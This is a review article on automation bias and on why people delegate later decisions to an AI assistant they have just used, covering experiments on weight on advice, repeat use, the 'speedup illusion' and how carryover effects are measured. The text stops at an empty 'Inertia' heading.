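# Automation bias and the delegation of later decisions to an AI just used

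## What automation bias is and what a follow-on decision is

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to do nothing because the aid gave no alert, when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Researchers first studied it among pilots in the 1990s. Others have since looked for it in hospitals, public offices and, more recently, among people who use chatbots. Most of their experiments examine single decisions, in which a person either follows an aid's advice or does not.

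People use AI assistants for several tasks in a row. Someone asks an assistant to correct the grammar in an email, gets good corrections, and then asks in the same window whether to accept a job offer. The assistant is already open, has just been useful, and takes only a few seconds to ask, but its grammar corrections are no evidence that it can judge the job offer. Whether to accept the job is a follow-on decision, meaning a decision that comes after a first use of an algorithm and that the person can again make alone or with the algorithm. Research on automation bias explains only part of what can go wrong at that point.

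### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission happens when a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots with that checklist shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the automated aid raised no alarm. Examples are a pilot on autopilot who does not notice a slow loss of altitude, though the altimeter shows it, and a writer who sends an email with a misspelled name because the spell-checker did not underline it.

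In both cases, the person must have access to the contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not count it as automation bias. They distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and describe the strong form as deference to a supposed authority.

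Automation complacency is a related term for poor monitoring of a system, usually because the system has seemed reliable. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that researchers disagree on whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena; they use the words interchangeably. The distinction is useful in practice because complacency is a lapse of attention that can occur even when the system makes no mistakes, whereas automation bias affects decisions and becomes visible only when the system is wrong.

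### The flight-simulation experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), a classic laboratory demonstration, compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over the eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone.

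Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The first group caught about 59% of the events and the second 97%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen, and 23% followed all six. The results for wrong instructions have no comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions.

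In the experiment reported in the 1999 article, students with a very reliable aid did somewhat better over all 100 events than students without one, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The abstract's statement that participants without automation outperformed those with the aid applies only to the events that the aid missed. Because the aid helped on most events and created new errors on a few, the experiment is weak evidence that people would do better to switch such aids off.

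The students also did not think the aid was infallible. They estimated its reliability in announcing events at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the strongest correlation in the data (0.66) was between feeling that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map and following more wrong instructions. The answers came from a questionnaire that 39 people filled in afterwards, and some of them may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done.

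### Misuse and disuse

Leaning too heavily on a machine is only one way to use it badly. In a 1997 paper that later work on automation took as a starting point, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions; automation bias belongs here. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. (They added a third term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what this does to the people who work with it.)

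Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the detector will also ignore the true alarm. Later research describes a similar pattern called algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, often after seeing it err. The same person can rely on an assistant too much for one task and too little for another, accepting its view of a contract without reading the contract but refusing its help with a spreadsheet that it would have got right.

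### Where the bias does not appear

Some careful experiments have looked for automation bias and not found it. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score and told the others that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted.

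If people are especially inclined to follow machines, more of them should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when they believe the score came from an algorithm.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies were small and could easily be due to chance. Even with both samples pooled, the researchers could only expect to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so they may have missed a weaker effect. In the third study, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants' advice. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of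 families of benefits fraud, relying on an algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second study, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The evidence is weak, since the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) and the third study found the reverse, with 5.0% dismissing the teacher when the surname was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch. They attribute the reversal to the scandal. In the second study, the pattern was no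 stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

These experiments test a narrower question than Skitka's did. They compare a machine with a human adviser but have no group that received no advice, so they cannot show how much the score influenced people. Their tasks also have no correct answer. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, whereas a board member who has read that a score is 95% accurate might reasonably prefer it to one officer's impressions. The Dutch studies are still evidence against the idea that people defer to a recommendation simply because a computer produced it.

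Findings in the wider literature are also mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the positive results came from paid online workers who judged things they had no stake in, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. But expertise does not always prevent automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms.

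In the experiment behind *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people took emissions figures from tables in company reports. The researchers gave them suggested answers labelled as AI output and made some of the answers wrong on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The same report concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

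### Trust, reliance and delegation

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and the distinction shows why excessive trust alone does not explain how people use machines. The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable use of what the system produces. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A tired person may also accept an assistant's answer even if they don't trust the assistant much.

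Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also describe its specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the whole system. The email and the job offer involve different functions. A person whose trust is not specific will conclude from the corrected email that the assistant is good in general, rather than just good at grammar.

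Consultation means asking an AI for information or advice while keeping the final decision, whereas delegation means letting its output or action stand as the decision. Someone who asks the assistant which questions to put to the new employer is consulting it. Someone who asks "Should I take the job?" and does whatever it answers has delegated the decision, even though they sign the contract themselves. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a person who weighs the advice and agrees with it does the same thing as a person who never weighed it.

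Neither is automation bias in itself. To show bias in the job offer case, one would have to identify something the person knew or could easily have found out, for example that the new salary would not cover the rent, and show that it should have changed the decision but did not.

### Four kinds of follow-on decision

Human-factors researchers have long had a name for the underlying choice. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), an "automation usage decision" is any choice between relying on automation and doing the job by hand or with simpler means. People can get it wrong because they misjudge what each option is worth, or because it does not occur to them that there are two options. A follow-on decision is a choice of this sort with a history behind it, and the history can bear on it in different ways:

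- The same task again. The person has a second email to correct. The first result is good evidence about the second, provided that the person looked at it closely enough to know whether it was right.
- The next step of one task. The assistant has corrected the email, and the person asks it to decide whether the tone is too sharp to send. The assistant's wording is already in the draft, so going back to deciding alone means reconsidering work that seemed finished.
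- A different task with the same assistant, as with the job offer. The first result may be worth very little as evidence here, however good it was.
- A standing permission to act. The person lets the assistant answer recruiters' emails without asking each time. One choice then settles many later ones, including some that the person did not foresee, and unless something prompts a review there may be no later moment at which to choose again.

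In all four cases, following a bad recommendation and choosing the machine again are different behaviours. The experimenters assigned Skitka's students their aid, and it stayed on for all eight trials. The students' errors show how people treat a recommendation already in front of them, but not whether they would have switched the aid on for a ninth trial. The Dutch participants also received the score whether they wanted it or not. By contrast, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people chose to use AI, but not whether they followed wrong advice. In its experiment, people who had just done two tasks with a chatbot chose AI for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone.

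Automation bias and the decision to use an assistant again can occur separately. A translator may open an assistant for every paragraph and still check every line it produces, while someone who uses one twice a year may copy out whatever appears. The causes may also differ, since following a wrong answer depends on what evidence a person looks at, while choosing the assistant again depends on what they expect to gain from it.

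Automation bias and the delegation of later decisions may also reinforce each other. A person who does not check an AI's answers will seldom discover an error, and so will have little reason to stop asking it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly suggested that repeated experience with systems that perform well could make officials more deferential over time. They proposed experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly, whereas their own participants had made a single decision about three teachers.

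## How reliance and later delegation are measured

An experiment on follow-on decisions has to measure how far people follow an AI's advice and whether they choose to use the AI again when they don't have to. Researchers were measuring how far people follow automated advice long before chatbots existed. Their methods for measuring repeat use are less settled, and a high rate of it is easy to misinterpret.

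### Weight on advice

Many experiments on advice use the judge-advisor design. A person (the judge) answers a question, sees advice from another person or a machine (the advisor), and then answers the same question again. Since the first answer is on record, researchers can calculate how far the person moved. If the answers are numbers, they usually report the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

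Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, learns that an algorithm's estimate is 140, and settles on 130. The advice was 40 higher than their guess and they raised their answer by 30, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first answer, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used this task. Participants estimated the number of people in ten photographs, from 15 in the easiest to 5,000 in the hardest. In the first experiment, everyone received the correct number as advice. Half read that it came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and half that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by about 0.11, and they gave advice from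 either source about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones.

Such figures depend on decisions about what to count. Bogert and colleagues use absolute distances, so a person who starts at 100, is advised 140 and moves away to 90 scores 0.25, the same as someone who moves to 110. With signed distances, the first person would score −0.25. The researchers drop trials in which the first answer equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. In the first experiment, they also excluded 14 people who always adopted or always ignored the advice. That may be reasonable in a study of what makes the weight vary, but in a study of automation bias, the people who always adopt the advice are the ones of interest.

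The way the weights are averaged matters even more. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a weight of 0.65 for advice from a company's AI and 0.55 for advice from a personal AI when a single model is fitted to all rounds. An alternative is to average the weight within each participant and then across participants, leaving out rounds where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and capping the results at 0 and 1. This gives 0.38 and 0.41, which reverses the order, although both differences are small. The fitted model gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. If someone ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away, the plain average of their weights is 0.40, while a least-squares fit to the two rounds gives 0.79.

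An average can also hide what individuals do. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from everyone averaging their own estimate with the advice, or from half adopting the advice and half ignoring it. People often do choose either their own estimate or the advice. The distinction matters for delegation because only those who adopt the advice have let it stand as their answer.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. A weight of 0.4 on an AI's advice, meaning a move of 40%, is therefore ordinary and would not by itself suggest special deference to machines.

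Whether a high weight is a mistake depends on whether the advice is correct. In the first photograph experiment the advice was always right, so adopting it was the best choice. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice twice the true number, so a participant who gave that advice a weight of 1 answered with double the true number. Researchers who measure appropriate reliance therefore also record whether the advice was correct.

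### Agreement and switching

Weight on advice needs answers on a numerical scale. For answers such as yes or no, researchers more often measure agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, and switching, the share of first answers that people change after seeing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight.

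Agreement rate and switching rate can give very different impressions of the same person. Suppose someone answers ten questions and already agrees with the AI on seven. After seeing the AI's answers, they change one of their other three to match. Their agreement rate is 80%, but it would have been 70% if they hadn't looked. Their switching rate is 10% of all questions, or a third of the questions where they first disagreed. A reader who sees only "switching rate" needs to know which of these the researchers calculated.

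Some experimenters show advice only when it differs from the participant's first answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did so in a task with two options, after a trial run in which none of ten students changed an answer that the model had confirmed. This saves time, but the participants learned the rule, and they could then tell that any advice would favor the option they hadn't chosen. The method also creates a problem for research on later delegation, because people who never see the AI agree with them would decide whether to use it again based on a distorted sample of its performance.

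In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Switching to the AI's answer cannot be calculated without that first answer. However, people using an assistant at home often ask it before they have formed a view, and committing to an answer first may make participants think harder. The standard design could therefore underestimate how readily people accept an AI's answer when they have none of their own.

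These measures work poorly for conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that advice in a chat doesn't arrive at a single moment, that a person can accept part of a reply and reject the rest, and that many requests have no correct answer to score against. In the earlier job offer example, the assistant sets out arguments on both sides and leans towards accepting, and the person finds the arguments useful but declines. Agreement would be scored as zero, even though the assistant may have shaped the whole decision.

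Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several replacements, including measuring the edit distance between a person's draft and the final text (roughly, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other), tracking how much of the AI's output people adopt from one turn to the next, and asking people days later whether they achieved what they wanted. They also recommend tracking whether people check the AI's output, for example by clicking on sources. Each measure captures only part of reliance. For example, a small edit distance shows that the writer kept the assistant's wording, but not whether they read it carefully first.

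### Observed use and stated preference

The simplest way to measure a follow-on decision is to offer people a task and a chatbot and record whether they use the chatbot. Yu and colleagues counted a participant as having used AI on a task if they typed at least one prompt. Some of those participants only wanted to check an answer they already had, and others prompted the model out of curiosity and ignored the reply. This measure combines consultation with delegation, so the share who delegated was no larger than the share who used AI, and probably smaller.

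Asking people what they would do costs less than observing them, but their answers can differ a lot from their behavior. Yu and colleagues gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, with GPT-4o available in a chat window below the answer box, and the participants used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI, choosing AI for 33%. The gap was wider on the easier versions, where participants used AI on 38% of tasks and the separate group chose it for 20%. For five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of the second group chose AI, yet between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

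The researchers interpret this gap as people underestimating their own use. That is plausible, but the study compared two groups rather than each person's forecast with their own behaviour. The question also asked how people would prefer to complete the task, which is not quite a prediction. Only the people doing the tasks had a chatbot in front of them, so part of the gap may reflect the effect of having the tool present rather than poor self-knowledge. Either way, a survey of preferences could seriously underestimate how often people will turn to an assistant that is already open.

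Evidence about everyday life relies heavily on such surveys. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, looked at research on people who take questions about health, law, money and relationships to chatbots. They note that most of it measures intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in decisions that matter. They define delegation as building an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of one's own. By that standard, they find too little evidence to estimate how common delegation is. For example, a survey in which half of the respondents had asked a chatbot about a symptom would not show what they did with the reply.

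### Why repeated use does not prove a carryover effect

People who give an assistant one decision can be much more likely to give it the next even when using it has no effect on anyone. A company that finds this pattern in its records therefore can't conclude from it alone that the first use led to the second.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are keen on AI and delegate any given decision with probability 0.8, while the other half are reluctant and delegate with probability 0.2. These probabilities never change. On the first decision, 400 keen people and 100 reluctant ones delegate. Of these 500, 320 keen people and 20 reluctant ones delegate the next decision too, for a rate of 68%. The 500 who decided alone the first time are 100 keen people and 400 reluctant ones. Eighty from each group delegate the next decision, for a rate of 32%.

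The gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from who was in each group. An experimenter can remove it by randomly assigning who uses the AI first. Each group of 500 then contains about 250 keen and 250 reluctant people, and about 50% of each group delegates the next decision.

Now suppose that a first use raises everyone's probability of delegating later by 0.1. In the company's records, 78% of people who used the AI the first time would delegate later, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Only ten points of that 46-point gap are due to the first use. With random assignment, the rates would be 60% and 50%, and the difference would equal the true effect.

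| | Later delegation after AI use | Later delegation after deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| People choose, no effect | 68% | 32% |
| Random assignment, no effect | 50% | 50% |
| People choose, effect of 0.1 | 78% | 32% |
| Random assignment, effect of 0.1 | 60% | 50% |

Economists faced this problem in studies of employment, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this true state dependence if the earlier experience changes later behaviour, and spurious state dependence if it only reflects lasting differences between people. He illustrates the distinction by imagining that each person draws balls from their own urn, with a red ball meaning that the event occurs. If the urns hold different mixtures and each ball is put back, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again, even though their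 earlier draws did not change the urns. If the urns all start with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes a later red draw more likely.

A person's tendency to delegate may drift at random, regardless of their earlier choices, so that recent choices predict the next one better than old choices do. For example, a person with a deadline this week might hand every email to an AI assistant on Monday and Tuesday and none the week after. Monday's use would predict Tuesday's because the deadline caused both. Adjusting for each person's usual level of use would not remove this correlation, because the deadline is temporary.

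When researchers cannot assign the first use, they can follow the same people over many decisions and try to separate the effect of earlier use from unmeasured differences between people. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment still made later employment more likely after he allowed for such differences, but methods that handled them badly greatly exaggerated the effect. More recent statistical work, such as *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026), still treats this separation as the central difficulty. When people choose between deciding alone, consulting an AI and delegating to it, models of this kind can only detect changes in how the options compare. If delegating yesterday made all three more attractive by the same amount, the choices would not show it.

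### The parts of a good experiment

A convincing test of whether one use of AI leads to another would have five parts. Few experiments have all five, and what a study can establish depends on which are missing.

- Random first exposure. The experimenter decides by lot who does the opening tasks with AI and who does them alone. Without this, a prior preference for AI can produce the whole difference, as it did in the example of the 1,000 people.
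- A control group with no exposure. These people do neither version of the opening tasks. If AI users later choose AI more often than people who worked alone, AI use may have drawn the first group in, or working alone may have put the second group off. Only a comparison with people who did neither can separate the two. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the control group filled in a personality questionnaire, and people who had worked alone later chose AI about as often as they did.
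- A free later choice. Everyone then gets new tasks and may do them with or without AI. Without this choice, as in Skitka's experiment, a study cannot show whether people would have turned to the AI again.
- A measure of accuracy. Researchers need to know how often the AI was right, how well people do alone, and how good the final answers were. Otherwise they cannot tell over-reliance from sensible learning. Someone who scores 60% alone and has just watched an assistant get nine out of ten right has a good reason to use it again for the same sort of task.
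- A delayed follow-up. A choice made two minutes later may reflect an open window and a rhythm of typing prompts. Without a second measurement after days or weeks, a brief effect of this sort looks the same as a new habit.

Measuring delegation after a long delay creates its own problems. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang introduced a random half of their professional participants to ChatGPT in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. Two months later, 42% of that half reported having used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. By then, the researchers had to rely on self-reports, 17% of participants no longer responded, and many in the comparison group had started using ChatGPT on their own. Laboratory studies can record the choice to delegate directly, but they rarely follow participants for two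 months.

Even a complete experiment of this kind would show only that the first use affected later delegation, not why. To learn why, researchers also have to vary the second task, or ask people before and after the first use how accurate they think the AI is and compare the change in their answers with the change the evidence justified.

### Intended delegation over seven tasks

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, followed 56 participants at the Politecnico di Milano over a short series of tasks and gave them more than a yes-or-no choice. Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as what happened after the person held the blanket. They then saw an answer presented as an AI's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated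 the answers for 29 participants, with deliberate errors added for some. The other 27 saw the correct answers but weren't told they were correct.

After each video, participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They also said what they would do if they had to summarise a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate the task fully. Across 392 trials, they chose AI with verification 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%. A binary measure of use would have recorded "AI" in 71% of trials, without showing that participants intended to check the output in more than four-fifths of those.

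When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of their choosing more delegation were about 15 times as high. But in 79% of the trials where trust was 3 or 4, the participant wanted to verify the output or do without it. This supports Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

Intended delegation also rose during the session. With each task, the odds of choosing a greater degree of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), after adjustment for trust and the experimental conditions. If this estimate is accurate, the odds would rise by a factor of about 3.3 over six steps. A person with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation after the first video would then have about a 27% chance after the seventh, at the same level of trust. Trust showed no comparable rise, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change.

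The trend is weak evidence of a carryover effect. Every participant saw an answer attributed to an AI on every trial, so there is no comparison group to show how choices would have changed without it. Chiatti and colleagues call the result exploratory and say it could reflect learning, growing comfort or fatigue. It could also be a reasonable response to good performance, since nearly half of the participants saw only correct answers.

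Another problem is that the 31 people in the earlier cohort all saw the videos in the same order, so each late task was always the same video, perhaps one that made delegation look attractive. The researchers randomised the order for the 25 people who came later. When they adjusted for the individual videos, the estimate hardly changed (1.24), but the confidence interval became 1.00 to 1.53, so the data are barely inconsistent with no trend.

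The choices were also only stated intentions. Participants who picked full delegation still had the same work to do on the next video. Promising to verify took no effort, so the 58.7% may well be higher than the share who would really have checked. The participants were also used to judging AI output. Their average age was 24, and 45 of the 56 studied computer science and engineering. People with less experience might trust the answers more or refuse them more often, and there is no way to tell which from this study.

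### Recording delegation as it happens

Because of these limits, Chiatti and colleagues propose logging delegation while people work instead of asking them about it. They have not yet built or tested the method. For each task, the log would record scope, oversight and recovery. Scope is how much of the work the person hands over and how central that work is to the result. Oversight is what they do to check the work, such as replaying part of a video or editing a draft. Recovery is whether they notice a problem and take the work back.

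In the proposed study, students would watch recorded lessons and answer timed questions. They could ask the AI to find the relevant passage or draft an answer, but would remain responsible for what they submitted. One student might have the AI order the steps of an explanation, then replay a single passage, accept half of the summary, and take over after spotting a mistake. A survey would record all this only as "used with verification". The researchers want to analyse handover, checking and recovery together because a large handover followed by a quick recovery may involve better oversight than a small one that nobody checks.

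A log of this kind would still miss anything that doesn't show on the screen. A student who reads a draft closely and agrees with it leaves much the same record as one who glances at it and moves on. Planting errors would help, because researchers could see who corrected them. The proposal includes wrong answers for this purpose, and would also vary the time available, the stakes and how competent the AI appears. But every condition starts people off with the AI. To measure a carryover effect, the researchers would have to add a group that does the first lessons without the AI and only then chooses whether to use it.

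## Why people choose AI again after using it

People who have just used an AI assistant might choose it again because they overestimate how much time it saves, because continuing to use it takes less thought than making a new choice, or because they have learned that it is useful. A company's usage records would look the same in all three cases, but telling people how long tasks really take will change their behaviour only if they overestimate the time saved.

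### Two opening tasks with GPT-4o

Yu and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 participants in total, using GPT-4o as the chatbot. In the last study, they looked for a carryover effect by randomly assigning 592 American adults to five groups. Two groups had to use the chatbot for a pair of small tasks, which were easy for one group and harder for the other. Another two groups did easy or harder tasks alone, and a control group did no opening tasks. Everyone then received two new easy tasks, about as hard as finding the spelling mistake in a nine-word sentence, and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

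People who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the two later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. That is about one extra use for every three people over the two tasks. The gap appeared on the first task and persisted on the second.

The opening use of AI seems to have produced this gap, since working alone did not lower later use relative to the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of using it on a later task were about 2.4 times as high as in the control group after two harder tasks with the chatbot, and 3.8 times as high after two easy ones. (The evidence is less solid for the harder opening tasks. That group used the chatbot more than people who had done harder tasks alone, but after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was not significant, with p = 0.12.)

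The easy opening tasks had at least as large an effect as the harder ones. This is surprising because GPT-4o slowed people down on easy tasks in another of the studies, so people who judged it by the time it took should have become less keen to use it. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, and the easy opening tasks were also more like the ones that followed. Still, people do not seem to have needed the AI to actually save them time before they chose it again.

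Some of the extra use may not have been delegation, because a single prompt was enough to count as using the AI. In another of the studies, one participant who had to name an Olympic medalist typed "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?" and so already had an answer. Another had decided what to do about a runaway trolley and only wanted the chatbot to write the justification. Both would count the same as someone who pasted in the question and copied the reply.

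### The speedup illusion

To find out what people expect from AI, Yu and colleagues used two samples. They asked 600 people to read descriptions of short tasks and predict how long each would take them, alone and with help. Another 1,001 people did the tasks while a hidden timer ran, and the researchers decided at random who worked alone and who had to use the chatbot. The team defines the speedup illusion with an inequality:

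t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

Here t_H is the average time people take to do a task alone, t_A is the average time with AI, and the hats mark the average predictions. The left side is the saving people expect, and the right side is the saving they get. Averaged over all tasks, the expected saving was 99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 seconds. The actual saving was 93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers made the same comparison for mental effort, which people rated from 1 to 7.

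| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted their unaided times fairly well, but with AI they took twice as long as they had expected. On the easy versions, they took 70.2 seconds with the chatbot and 60.2 alone. Since half of the tasks were easy, this implies that the chatbot saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder ones. The effect varied a good deal by task. The chatbot saved people 89 seconds on a five-sentence review of a water bottle but added 35 seconds when they had to say what colour white and black make.

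Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds on their prompts and 37.6 seconds on dealing with the replies. Even those who pasted the instructions into the chat took 66 seconds in all. People may predict the time savings badly because they picture the reply appearing almost at once and forget the time they spend typing and reading. They expected less from human help, predicting a saving of only about 11 seconds when the helper was a highly intelligent fellow participant.

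A companion study of 1,237 people by the same team, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds overall, but it saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no reliable difference on easy ones. Their expectations were furthest off for a small logic problem, where they thought AI would save more than two minutes. Those who used it took almost two minutes longer, apparently because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. GPT-4o took only about three seconds to reply on an average task, so a faster model would hardly have helped, though an assistant that could read the task from the screen without a prompt might have.

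In the companion study, frequent AI users did not make smaller errors than people who seldom used it. Everyday use may not correct the illusion because it offers no comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a sentence can see how long that took, but not how long they would have needed to fix it themselves. In the experiment behind *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), by contrast, players deciding whether to let an algorithm set their prices saw the average profits that earlier players had made with and without it.

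### Does the illusion explain repeat use?

Yu and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which using AI makes people more optimistic about the time it saves, so they use it again. At the end of the carryover experiment, participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, that doing the tasks alone was faster than doing them with AI. Those who had started with the chatbot agreed less, by about a third of a point. Across the experiment, people who agreed less were also more likely to have used the chatbot on the later tasks. Many participants gave speed as their reason, both for using the chatbot and for working alone.

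The change in belief was small. On average, people who had started with the chatbot still thought, correctly, that working alone was faster, but they had become less sure of it. A more serious problem is that people answered the question about speed after making their later choices. Someone who had just used the chatbot to find another word for "enjoy" might have called it quick to make sense of that choice. The loop requires the belief to change before the choice, and this experiment cannot establish that order.

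Differences between people also fit poorly with the idea that people use AI mainly because they expect it to save time. If that were the main reason, the same traits should predict both expected savings and use. In the prediction sample, people who disliked effortful thinking expected AI to save more time, but in the study where people could freely use the chatbot, people with this trait were no more likely to use it. People with a favourable attitude to AI did use it more, but they did not expect larger savings. These results come from separate samples and concern lasting differences between people, so a carryover effect could still work through beliefs about time.

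People might also choose AI again because it reduced their effort. When the researchers decided who used the chatbot, using it lowered reported effort by 0.62 points, with significant reductions on 17 of the 24 tasks. It may also have improved the answers slightly, since the researchers discarded 2.3% of answers from people with AI as wrong or careless, compared with 4.7% from people working alone.

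In the carryover experiment, people chose whether to use AI. Those who used it reported slightly more effort and took about seven seconds longer than those who did not. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI assistance can backfire. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because the people who used the chatbot may have been those who found the task hard, and anyone who used it to check a finished answer was bound to take longer.

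Someone who accepts a ten-second delay in order to think less may be making a sensible choice. They are mistaken if they believe they are saving time, and the choice may be a bad one if the habit does harm later. For example, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had got their answers directly from an AI were afterwards more ready to skip problems. Using AI first does not seem to make people choose it again by changing how much effort they expect it to save, since that estimate did not differ significantly between people who had started with AI and people who had started alone.

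### Inertia

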